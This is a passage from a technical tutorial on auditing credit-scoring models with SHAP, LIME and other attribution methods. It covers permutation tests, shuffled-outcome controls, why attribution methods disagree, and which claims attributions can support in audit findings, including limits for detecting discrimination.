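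Using held-out rows prevents a model from getting credit for memorising the rows being explained, but a mean absolute SHAP value still counts a contribution in the wrong direction as much as one in the right direction. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, multiplied each SHAP value by the row's outcome, 1 or 0, before averaging. On rows the trees had not seen, this removed the spurious importance of an arbitrary ID number, because its contributions were in the right direction no more often than expected by chance.

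The auditor should also compare the sizes of SHAP values, since percentages of the total can mislead. Suppose three features have mean absolute SHAP values of 0.20, 0.04 and 0.02 in the real model, and 0.02 each after outcome shuffling. The second feature's value is twice as large in the real model as in the shuffled one. But its share of the total is 15% in the real model and 33% in the shuffled one, so comparing shares would make its real attribution look weaker than noise.

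### Permutation p-values

If $m$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number whose result matches or beats the real one, the permutation p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

For example, if 2 of 99 shuffled columns have a mean absolute SHAP value at least as large as the real column's, then $p = 3/100 = 0.03$. If the real column were as meaningless as the shuffled ones, a p-value this low would occur at most 3% of the time.

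The added 1 counts the real order, which is one of the possible orders. Many programs leave out this 1 and report $b/m$. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that this understates the p-value by about $1/m$ and can give zero, which is impossible when every permutation is counted.

The number of shuffles therefore limits how strong the evidence can be. Five shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/6, or 0.17, even if the real column scores higher than all of them. It takes 19 to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01, while the 200 in the Parkinson's study could reach 1/201. An auditor who tests 20 columns and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm can require a p-value of at most $0.05/20 = 0.0025$ for each, which takes at least 399 shuffles per column.

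*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the shuffled arrangements all differ from one another and from the real one. The proof also requires that shuffling would not change the data's distribution if the null hypothesis were true. Monthly records of the same borrowers violate this condition because each borrower's records resemble each other from month to month, so the auditor should move each borrower's records together.

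### Random features as a threshold

Hameed and colleagues added random features and outcome shuffling to deletion tests as "guardrails". They used the performance of a model trained on shuffled outcomes as a lower limit, which helped show that the earlier deletion tests had used unrealistic replacement values.

They also added four columns of normally distributed random numbers to each dataset. For a global ranking, the threshold is the position of the highest-ranked random column. For local attributions, they averaged each random column's rank over the rows and used the best average as the threshold. They advise against interpreting changes in performance once the test reaches features ranked below the threshold.

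Summing the attributions of a categorical feature's one-hot columns moved the threshold further down the ranking. Ranked separately, many of these columns had attributions so small that they fell below the random numbers, even when the feature as a whole mattered.

Comparing a feature with only four random columns is a lenient test. If a useless feature is equally likely to take any rank among them, it outranks all four one time in five, which matches the lower limit of the p-value formula for $m = 4$. In a model with 20 useless features, about four would pass on average.

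Normally distributed numbers are also a poor match for most columns in a credit table. They take a different value in every row, which gives a tree far more places to split than a yes-or-no column does. It is better to compare each column with a shuffled copy of itself, which has the same values and frequencies. Loecher describes an older method by Sandri and Zuccolotto that adds such copies to correct another importance measure. One enlarged table can test every column at once, but the model can then split on the copies instead of the real features, which can change how it uses the real ones. Shuffling columns one at a time avoids this but is slower.

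### 173 genes for 199 peptides

González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, applied column shuffling to a dataset of 199 mutant peptides, which are short protein fragments from tumours. The task was to predict which peptides would provoke an immune response and so might be useful in a cancer vaccine. Of the 199, 129 had provoked a response. The seven features included the gene that the peptide came from (173 values) and the HLA allele (31 values), which identifies the variant of the molecule that displays the peptide on the cell surface.

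González trained twelve families of models and explained them all with the same SHAP procedure. In the five families that gave each gene its own weight, the gene column received 68.7% to 81.7% of the total mean absolute SHAP value, and HLA received at most 14.3%. In the six tree-based families, the gene column received at most 3.7%, and HLA received 36.9% to 59.7%. The attributions were more even in the twelfth family, which classifies a peptide by its nearest neighbours.

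To test whether the gene column's share of the attribution was justified, González shuffled the three categorical columns, retrained the models and recomputed the SHAP values, running the whole procedure five times. The paper calls this a "shuffled-label control", but it is column shuffling, because the labels are gene names and other categories and the outcomes stayed in place.

The table shows the results for the five families that assign a weight to each gene. The shares after shuffling follow from the ratios that González reports. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5.

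| Model | Gene share, real | Gene share, shuffled | Balanced accuracy with genes | Balanced accuracy without genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 81.7% | 79% | 0.760 | 0.713 |
| Neural network | 71.8% | 71% | 0.709 | 0.724 |
| Support vector machine | 70.7% | 49% | 0.733 | 0.713 |
| Linear model, stochastic gradient descent | 69.1% | 71% | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| Logistic regression | 68.7% | 69% | 0.728 | 0.735 |

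In four of the five models, a meaningless column got almost the same share of the attribution as the real one. The support vector machine was the exception, but González drew no conclusion from it because its results varied implausibly little across shuffled runs.

For the last two columns, González removed features and repeated the whole cross-validation. Without the genes, average balanced accuracy across all twelve families fell from 0.719 to 0.714, though six families improved. Linear discriminant analysis fell by 0.047, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.100 between folds. Removing HLA as well made every family worse and lowered the average to 0.629. With HLA as the only feature, the average was 0.686.

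The genes were of so little use because 153 of the 199 peptides have a gene that no other peptide shares, and only three genes occur more than twice. When one of these 153 peptides is in the held-out fold, its gene does not appear in the training data.

### Whether SHAP failed

González concludes in the abstract that "SHAP can fail on high-cardinality categorical features", meaning columns with many categories. SHAP may instead have correctly described models that had memorised noise, as in the employer example.

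The results fit the second reading better. Each gene's weight depends on about one peptide, so changing the gene changes the prediction a lot, and González acknowledges that this is "exactly what SHAP measures". The models had also trained on all 199 peptides, including the ones being explained, so the SHAP values reflected memorisation at its strongest. If SHAP itself favoured columns with many values, it should have done so for the tree models too, but the gene share was 0.0% for three of them.

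The settings of those models help explain why the genes' SHAP values were zero. The single decision tree required at least five peptides in each leaf, so the only gene it could separate from the rest was TP53, which occurs six times. LightGBM, a boosted-tree ensemble, required at least ten, and no gene occurs that often. These models could therefore hardly have memorised genes.

González did not check directly whether the predictions changed as the SHAP values implied, which would have settled the matter. Seven features form only 128 coalitions, so exact SHAP values take little computation, and an auditor could compare the results with them.

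The two interpretations call for different fixes. If SHAP had failed, a bank could keep its model and change the explanation method. If the model has memorised employers, changing the explanation method may hide the problem, but the model will still give employers meaningless weights. The bank would need to combine rare employers into larger groups, regularise more strongly or drop the column.

Changing the encoding is a riskier fix. González says the problem can't arise in an earlier study that replaced each category with its average outcome in the training data. But if a gene occurs only once, that average is the peptide's own outcome, so the model could memorise outcomes even more easily unless the average was calculated from other rows.

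### What the gene experiment leaves open

González's control shows how much credit a meaningless column can get, but a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the real column is meaningless. For example, HLA's real share of the credit was on average 3.01 times its shuffled share in the tree models, but only 1.03 times in the models with a weight per gene. Yet after González had removed the genes, also removing HLA lowered the balanced accuracy of logistic regression from 0.735 to 0.652. The mean absolute SHAP value didn't reveal that HLA was useful because weights fitted to noise can be as large as weights fitted to a real pattern.

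Using shares adds to the difficulty. In linear discriminant analysis, the shuffled gene column already had about 79% of the total, so even a real column with 100% would have had a ratio of only 1.27. González also shuffled three columns at once, so the change in one column's share depends partly on the changes in the other two.

The models kept the settings chosen for the real data, and there were only five shuffles. González reports ratios without p-values, but even if the real HLA column ranked above all five shuffled versions, the p-value for one model would be 1/6. Agreement among six tree models adds little evidence, since all six were trained on the same 199 peptides. The ablation gives better evidence that HLA matters.

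### Forests and features with many values

Tree models with small leaves can also give too much credit to columns with many distinct values. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) gives the example of a forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and an arbitrary passenger number. For one passenger, the passenger number had the second-largest SHAP value and ticket class had the smallest. Shuffling the passenger numbers barely changed the spread of that column's SHAP values.

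Because passenger number is stored as a single numeric column, a tree can split it at hundreds of points, and some will separate survivors from victims by luck. Loecher also simulated tables with 120 rows and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. The forests' SHAP values were larger for features with more distinct values, even when none of the five features was related to the outcome.

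The 2020 paper argues that this violates the missingness property, under which an absent feature gets zero. But the forest splits on these features, so they are present in the model and their non-zero SHAP values can be correct, because the mistake, as with the genes, was in the training.

With a random forest, the auditor can detect such mistakes with little extra computation. Each tree trains on rows drawn at random with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the rows. The auditor can compute a row's SHAP values once from the trees that trained on it (in-bag) and once from the trees that did not (out-of-bag). In one of Loecher's simulations, which used separate training and test data, the two versions agreed closely for the informative feature ($R^2$ of 0.91) but not for the other four ($R^2$ of at most 0.05).

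Loecher uses this to correct the SHAP values. The method fits a regression for each feature that predicts the out-of-sample values from the in-sample ones, then multiplies the in-sample values by the slope to get "shrunk" values. In the Titanic example, this made the passenger number's contribution very small. The shrunk values are a good warning of overfitting, but they shouldn't replace the originals in a refusal letter. If the deployed forest did use an arbitrary number against an applicant, the shrunk values would hide that.

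Deeper trees make the bias worse, according to simulations in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019), because they divide the data into smaller groups. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* uses this link between small groups and bias to find fragile attributions without retraining. It calculates how far each SHAP value could move if a few extra rows with unknown outcomes landed in the leaves. Suppose a leaf has 5 training rows, 4 of them defaults, so its output is 0.80. Two extra rows could lower the output to 4/7 (0.57) or raise it to 6/7 (0.86). In a leaf with 80 defaults among 100 rows, the output would stay between 0.78 and 0.80 after adding two rows.

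SHAP values are linear in the leaf outputs, so these ranges give an interval for each SHAP value. The method's pessimistic version places the extra rows in the worst-case positions, then takes the smallest absolute value in the interval as the feature's importance. This reduces importance most for features that depend on many small leaves.

The paper tested how well this and other scores separate 5 informative features from 45 useless ones with various numbers of values. The figures are the probability that a random informative feature ranks above a random useless one:

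| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Out-of-bag SHAP | 0.85 |
| Pessimistic interval | 0.83 |
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.82 |
| Loecher's shrunk SHAP | 0.79 |

These are averages over only five repetitions, so the differences between neighbouring scores may be due to chance. Loecher's 2020 version of this test had half as many rows and let the trees grow until a leaf could hold a single row. In that version, ordinary SHAP scored 0.66 and out-of-bag SHAP scored 0.73. The interval method is therefore a useful warning about small leaves, but there is little evidence that it finds useless features better than ordinary SHAP.

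### SHAP-XRT

Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, developed a test that sounds similar to column shuffling but answers a different question. It keeps the fitted model and looks at a single row. For a feature $j$ and a coalition $C$ of known features, the null hypothesis is

$$f(\tilde X_{C\cup\{j\}}) \overset{d}{=} f(\tilde X_C)$$

Here $\tilde X_C$ is the applicant's row with the features outside $C$ drawn at random, given the known ones, and $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". The hypothesis is that learning feature $j$ makes no difference to the distribution of the model's outputs. To test it:

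1. Draw a set of rows with $C$ and $j$ known, and summarise the model's outputs, for example by their mean.
2. Draw $K$ further sets with only $C$ known, and summarise each in the same way.
3. Count how many of the $K$ summaries are at least as high as the first, and use that count as $b$ in the p-value formula, with $m = K$.

This detects features that raise the output. For features that lower it, the auditor runs the test on $1 - f$.

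In the employer example, the output for a defaulter is always 0.90 when the employer is known, and 0.90 or 0.10 with equal probability when it is unknown. If each set has 20 rows, only about one in a million sets drawn without the employer averages 0.90. With 19 such sets, the p-value is almost certain to be 0.05, the lowest possible. The test correctly finds that the model responds to the employer, although column shuffling shows that the employer is useless for predicting default.

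A significant result doesn't show that the model uses the column either. The test draws unknown features conditional on the known ones, so in the earlier example of duplicated columns, learning the unused column C also reveals B and changes the distribution of outputs. Significance also doesn't imply a large effect. If each set has enough rows and the summary is the mean, any positive average contribution, however small, gives the lowest possible p-value.

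Teneggi and colleagues also connect the test to the changes in output that SHAP averages. If each set contains one row and the average change on learning feature $j$ is $\gamma$, the expected p-value is at most $1-\frac{K}{K+1}\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.20$ and $K = 19$ draws, this guarantees only an expected p-value of at most 0.81. With the same number of draws, the limit reaches 0.05 only if the feature moves the output from 0 to 1.

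A combined test of all coalitions uses twice the average of their p-values, weighted as in the Shapley formula. Rejecting the combined hypothesis means that the feature matters in at least one coalition. The corresponding limit on the expected p-value is $2\left(1-\frac{K}{K+1}\phi_j\right)$, which gives no information unless the SHAP value $\phi_j$ exceeds one half. Most SHAP values in a credit model are far smaller, so their size alone can't establish statistical significance.

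### Interpreting the results

A large attribution for a shuffled column can come from the attribution method or from the model. To tell which, the auditor changes the shuffled column's values in the retrained model and checks whether the predictions change. If they do, the model uses the column. If they never change, the correct SHAP value is zero under either value function, because the shuffled column carries no information about the other features.

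| Result | Points to | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| A shuffled column gets a large attribution, and changing its values moves the predictions | Model | It memorised noise, and the attribution describes this correctly |
| A shuffled column gets a large attribution, but changing its values never moves the predictions | Method | The software or its estimates are wrong |
| Signed attributions for the same rows agree closely between the real model and every model trained on shuffled outcomes | Method | The attributions don't depend on what the model learned |
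| Held-out accuracy is no better than with shuffled outcomes | Data or model | The table has no usable pattern, or the model failed to find it |
| The real column beats its shuffled versions, and held-out accuracy falls without it | Data | The column carries information that the model needs |
| The real column beats its shuffled versions, but a model retrained without it is just as accurate | Data | Other columns probably carry the same information |
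| The real column doesn't beat its shuffled versions, but held-out accuracy falls without it | Model | Weights fitted to noise are hiding a real effect, as with HLA in the linear models |
| In-bag and out-of-bag SHAP values for a feature are unrelated | Model | The forest overfitted that feature |

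## Finding out why attribution methods disagree

An auditor who explains the same refusal with both SHAP and LIME may get two different lists of reasons, even if both methods pass the randomisation tests. The methods may disagree because one of them is wrong or because they measure different things.

Take the model $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ and a row with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 2$. The average values of the two features are 1 and 2, so the prediction is 16 and the average prediction is 8.

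| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 3 | Change in output when the feature rises by one unit |
| SHAP | 8 | 0 | Contribution to the difference from the average prediction |

The gradient ranks $x_2$ first, while SHAP assigns it zero because its value in this row is the average. The auditor can confirm both results by querying the model. Raising $x_2$ by one unit adds 3 to the output, while raising $x_1$ by one unit adds 2. Setting $x_1$ to its average lowers the output by 8, while setting $x_2$ to its average changes nothing. Neither attribution contains an error, even though their rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value.

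### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024). They interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had seen methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the attribution values were not comparable between methods.

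Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top-k overlap |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k features that are in both lists at the same rank |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same rank and sign |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features |
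| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order |

Converting attributions to ranks doesn't make them comparable across methods. In the linear example, changing the units of $x_1$ or $x_2$ can change the gradient's ranking of the features but not SHAP's.

For tabular data, the researchers used German Credit, with 20 features, and COMPAS, with seven features for 4,937 criminal defendants. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and the models predicted the risk group it assigned to each defendant. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each dataset. They explained the logistic regression and neural network with LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's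 gradient by its value. For the two tree-based models, they compared only LIME and KernelSHAP.

For several defendants, at least 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations when explaining the neural network trained on COMPAS. Two pairs agreed strongly on every model that allowed gradients: plain gradients with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients. But both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The linear example had the same split, because the first pair returns slopes and the second returns contributions.

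Feature agreement was higher than most of the other measures, partly because it was calculated on the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and random lists would score 0.71 on average.

Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, possibly because it has more features and so more possible rankings. The methods also disagreed at least about as much on the neural networks as on the logistic regressions. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so each method may make its own errors. That may be part of the reason, but it can't explain why the methods also disagreed on logistic regressions. Random noise is also unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers had increased the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much.

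Krishna and colleagues' results vary too much between pairs of methods for one number to describe them. On photographs, for instance, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Sarpong and Commey summarise the study as finding a median rank correlation below 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues don't report that figure.

### How data scientists chose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed another 25 data scientists pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This isn't an estimate of how often methods disagree in practice, because the researchers chose which defendants to include, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of how they chose them.

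When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it appeared and gradient × input only 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, which can only show that an explanation is plausible. Almost a quarter of the reasons were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

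Participants answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. One participant's explanation, which is correct for the linear example, was that the two methods have different interpretations, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants a comparison with a baseline or an account of the model's behaviour near the row.

Fourteen of the 19 respondents had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreements, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used ad hoc rules or didn't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

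### Methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an explanation for the disagreements. They proved that eight common methods all fit a linear function $g$ to the model $f$ around the row $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the row, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the neighbourhood from which the method draws those changes, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches the model. The attribution consists of the coefficients of the best-fitting $g$. The methods differ in their neighbourhoods and in what $g$ has to match:

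| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Extremely small random changes | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Normally distributed noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | Normally distributed noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | The straight line from a row of zeros to $x_0$ | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The end of that line nearest $x_0$ | Slopes |
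| LIME | Features switched on or off, with more weight on rows closer to $x_0$ | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched on or off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion (feature ablation) | One feature switched at a time | Outputs |

A one-feature model from Sarpong and Commey, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, shows why the neighbourhood matters. The output rises steeply at first but is almost flat at $x = 1$, so the gradient there is only 0.034. With a reference value of 0, the SHAP value at the same point is 0.993, the whole difference from the reference prediction.

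If the auditor lowers $x$ from 1 to 0.9, the output falls by 0.004. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.003, while spreading the SHAP value evenly over the distance from 1 to 0 predicts 0.099. If the auditor sets $x$ to 0 instead, the output falls by 0.993, which is exactly the SHAP value, while the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.034.

Han and colleagues generalise this in what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ be the largest error that the best linear function makes anywhere in the input space. However well an attribution fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. Looking for the best attribution therefore makes sense only if we specify which changes to the row it should describe.

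For a linear model $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is zero, so the theorem doesn't explain the disagreement in the linear example. The methods disagree there because they report different quantities. Han and colleagues show that plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return a linear model's weights, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The auditor can convert one into the other. For example, multiplying the slopes 2 and 3 by the row's deviations from the average, 4 and 0, gives the SHAP values 8 and 0.

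For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend methods that return a linear model's weights. These weights suit someone who wants to know the slopes, but an applicant who asks why their risk is above average needs each feature's contribution. Two of the three recommended methods also need gradients, so they won't work on tree ensembles.

### Five checks for diagnosing a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods share such choices as the value function and baseline. They propose checking these choices, then measuring each method's approximation error. With checks for noise, interactions and correlated features added, the auditor can proceed as follows:

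1. **Match the output and the features.** Make sure that both methods explain the same fitted model, the same class, and either probability or log-odds. A similar model won't do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found across 24 tabular datasets that models of different types can make matching predictions and still get different attributions. Treat each categorical feature as one feature in both methods, and convert slopes into contributions where possible.
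2. **Match the value function and the background.** Use the same reference row or background rows wherever the methods allow it. In the linear example, Integrated Gradients gives 10 and 6 with a reference row of zeros, but 8 and 0 with the average row. If the methods can't share these settings, write down which question each one answers. The disagreement may need no further explanation.
3. **Compare the disagreement with the noise floor.** Run each method at least five times with new seeds and new background rows. Average the runs, and check whether the methods still rank the features differently.
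4. **Look for interactions and correlated features.** Test whether the effect of changing two features together equals the sum of their separate effects. Then add up the attributions of correlated features and compare the group totals.
5. **Measure the remaining approximation error.** Compare SHAP estimates with exact values from full enumeration or TreeSHAP, and give the other method a much larger sample. If a gap remains that none of the earlier checks explains, run both methods on a logistic regression to look for a software error.

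Patel's experiment shows how many things the first check has to match. The data had 12 features, encoded as 106 columns for the forest. If Patel had explained those columns separately, occupation alone would have had 15 attributions. The SHAP values were in units of probability, while each LIME coefficient for a numeric feature was a slope per standard deviation. With LIME's default settings, the coefficient would instead have been the effect of falling in a particular quarter of the feature's range.

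Noise can produce a disagreement that disappears when you average several runs. Suppose SHAP ranks income above debt in every run. In five LIME runs, income's attribution minus debt's is −0.03, 0.04, 0.01, 0.05 and −0.02. Two runs reverse SHAP's ranking, but the 95% interval for the average gap is −0.03 to 0.05, so LIME gives no clear ranking of the two features.

The earlier loan model shows how interactions cause disagreement when there is no noise and every method uses the same reference row:

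| Method | Late payment | High debt | Late payment, without the interaction | High debt, without the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × change in the feature | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The three methods differ only in how much of the $0.30AB$ interaction they assign to each feature, so they would all give the same answer without that term.

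Correlated features can cause disagreement even without interactions. *GRANITE* (2026) gives an example in which $x_4$ enters the model only as $2x_4$. The interventional approach shows its effect as a straight line, while the conditional approach adds a curve because $x_4$ is correlated with another feature. In the earlier example of duplicated columns, interventional SHAP gives the columns 0.20 and 0, while conditional SHAP gives each 0.10, but both total 0.20. If group totals agree like this, the methods disagree only about how to divide the credit within the group.

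Approximation error needs its own check because repeated runs can all be wrong in the same way, like the earlier layer-1 estimates.

### Choosing a favourite

A bank can reasonably prefer SHAP if it wants to compare applicants with an average. It should decide this before seeing any results, because otherwise it can pick whichever explanation is more convenient.

Faithfulness scores seem to offer a more objective choice, but the winner depends on the score. Feature ablation did best on the correlation score in the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, but in one group of accurate models, LIME was the most stable under small changes to the input. Its attributions moved by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.64 for feature ablation and 1.36 for KernelSHAP. (The KernelSHAP figure probably includes a lot of sampling noise.)

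Han and colleagues showed that which method does best can depend on how the test alters the data. They explained a neural network that predicts countries' life expectancy, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. The less the output changed, the better the method had done. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. Each method did best when the altered inputs were similar to those over which it approximates the network.

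*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares faithfulness scores on tabular classification problems and finds that they also conflict. Removing features and retraining the model may not distinguish between attribution methods at all. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces a new attribution method, the global rankings from different methods scored within about 1.7% of each other on this test with real tabular data.

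### Averaging and voting

Averaging works when the attributions are estimates of the same quantity, such as SHAP runs with different seeds. But the average of a slope and a contribution has no clear meaning. In the linear example, averaging the gradient and SHAP gives 5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. If $x_2$ is measured in months and the bank converts it to years, its slope rises from 3 to 36 while the SHAP values stay the same. The average for $x_2$ is then 18, so $x_2$ ranks first, although the model's predictions haven't changed.

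Dividing each attribution by its total before averaging reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The change of units still raises the average share of $x_2$ from 30% to 47%.

Averaging two kinds of SHAP avoids the problem of units, but the result can fail to describe either the model or the data. For the duplicated columns, the average of interventional and conditional SHAP is 0.15 for B and 0.05 for C. C should get zero if the values describe the model, because the model doesn't read it. If they describe the data, B and C should get equal values, because they carry exactly the same information.

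The result of a vote among attribution methods depends on which methods are included. If the auditor uses plain gradients, SmoothGrad and SHAP on the linear example, two of the three methods rank $x_2$ first. If the auditor replaces SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients, using the average row as the baseline, two of the three rank $x_1$ first. Methods that use similar calculations tend to agree, so three votes may provide only one or two independent pieces of evidence.

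### Reporting only what the methods share

An auditor could also report only the features that every method ranks near the top, but this can drop a real reason for a refusal because one method missed it. Each added method can shorten the list but never lengthen it, and a bad method shortens it most. Suppose several methods agree on the top three of ten features, and the auditor adds another that ranks features at random. Each of the three then has only a 30% chance of staying on the list.

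*GRANITE* looks for regions of the data in which the explanations agree. For example, the loan model reduces to $f = 0.20 + 0.50A$ among applicants with high debt, so SHAP, LIME and the gradient all give late payment 0.50 if the reference row also has high debt. But these explanations compare the applicant only with other people who have high debt, so they can't measure how much the debt itself contributed.

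### Agreement can come from a shared mistake

If KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP use the same background rows and agree to within rounding error, that is good evidence that both have calculated the Shapley values correctly. It doesn't show that the background was suitable or that the column labels were right, because a mistake in the shared inputs will affect both results.

SHAP and LIME also share a weakness, because both query the model on rows that may be impossible. For the earlier model that behaved strangely when the duplicated columns differed, SHAP gives −0.15 for B and 0.35 for C. LIME, with the same weighting as in the loan example, gives −0.37 and 0.63. The signs and order match, but both results depend on the model's output for applicants who could not exist.

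Someone can exploit this to hide discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which Slack and colleagues trained models that discriminated on realistic data but behaved differently on the artificial rows that LIME and KernelSHAP generate. Both methods' explanations then showed no discrimination. An auditor who took the methods' agreement as confirmation would have approved a discriminatory model.

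Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to control the amount of disagreement during training. The agreement may be genuine if the training made the model simpler. But because the developer selected for it, it is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

Even correct attributions that agree exactly may not answer the auditor's question. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that we can conclude nothing definite about a model from a local explanation unless we also know that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. SHAP and Integrated Gradients averaged over the same background rows both give 0.2 for each of the two earlier one-feature models, although a small increase in the feature raises one model's output and lowers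 the other's.

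## Writing an audit finding that rests on attributions

Other people may dispute an audit finding, and SHAP values alone support few of the claims a bank wants to make. Sarpong and Commey list three claims from published applied papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

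An auditor should therefore start from the claim and work back to the evidence:

| Claim | What SHAP values can support | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses this feature | An exact non-zero interventional value shows that it does | Changing the feature in real applicants' rows |
| This feature was a main reason for the refusal | Its rank, compared with a stated group of applicants | Replacing features singly and in pairs, and a check for automatic rules |
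| Changing this feature would change the decision | Very little | Running the model on the changed row |
| The model does not rely on a protected trait | Very little | Changing the trait, comparing outcomes between groups, and retraining without suspect features |

### Whether the model uses a feature

If a column's interventional SHAP value is exact and non-zero, it proves that the model uses the column. An estimated value doesn't prove this, because sampling error can give an unused column a small value. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the column.

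Querying the model directly is a more convincing way to show that it uses a feature than citing attributions. The auditor takes 1,000 real applicants, replaces the feature's value in each row with another applicant's, and counts how many predictions change. A single change shows that the model uses the feature. If nothing changes, the finding should give the number of rows and values tried. For a tree ensemble, the auditor can rule out any effect by checking that the feature appears in none of the splits.

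None of this shows that the feature helps to predict default. The auditor can test that with the shuffled controls and by retraining the model without the feature.

### Whether a change would reverse the decision

In the earlier loan model, the applicant's predicted probability of default was 0.70, and the SHAP values were 0.35 for late payment and 0.25 for high debt. Suppose the bank refuses anyone above 0.25. Without the late payment, the model's output for this applicant would be 0.20, so the bank would have approved the loan. Without the high debt, the output would be 0.30, and the bank would still have refused. Subtracting the SHAP value for late payment from the prediction leaves 0.35, which wrongly suggests that the bank would have refused this applicant even without the late payment.

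The auditor has to run the model on the changed row, recalculating any columns that depend on the edited one. The result describes the model's decision on that day. It doesn't show that the applicant would become a safer borrower, or that next year's model would approve them.

### Why a low SHAP value does not rule out discrimination

Suppose a model predicts default from missed rent payments and ignores ethnicity:

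$$f = 0.10 + 0.40R$$

$R$ is 1 if the applicant has missed rent. There are two ethnic groups of equal size, and $R$ is 1 for 60% of the first and 20% of the second. The bank refuses anyone above 0.30, so it refuses 60% of the first group and 20% of the second.

For an applicant from the first group who has missed rent, the prediction is 0.50 and the average prediction is 0.26. If the auditor includes ethnicity among the columns to explain, the SHAP values are:

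| Feature | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Missed rent | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Ethnicity | 0 | 0.04 |

The interventional zero is correct, as it was for the sex column in the earlier census example. The conditional value shows that ethnicity and rent records are related, but it doesn't measure the difference in refusals. An approved applicant from the first group who has never missed rent also gets 0.04 for ethnicity. Only a comparison of refusal rates shows the gap of 40 percentage points.

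Lenders use this kind of data. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending.

The auditor can follow up such a gap by retraining the model without the rent records. If the new model is nearly as accurate and the gap shrinks, the bank has an alternative that affects the two groups more equally. The auditor can also compare refusal rates for applicants with similar risk, although the bank knows the repayment history only of people it lent to.

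When the model uses the trait directly, the trait can change decisions even if its SHAP value is small. If an applicant's prediction is 0.305 and the cut-off is 0.30, an effect of 0.01 is enough to cause the refusal. The auditor should change the trait in every applicant's row and count the decisions that change, because the average effect can be small even when some decisions change.

### US law on reasons for refusal

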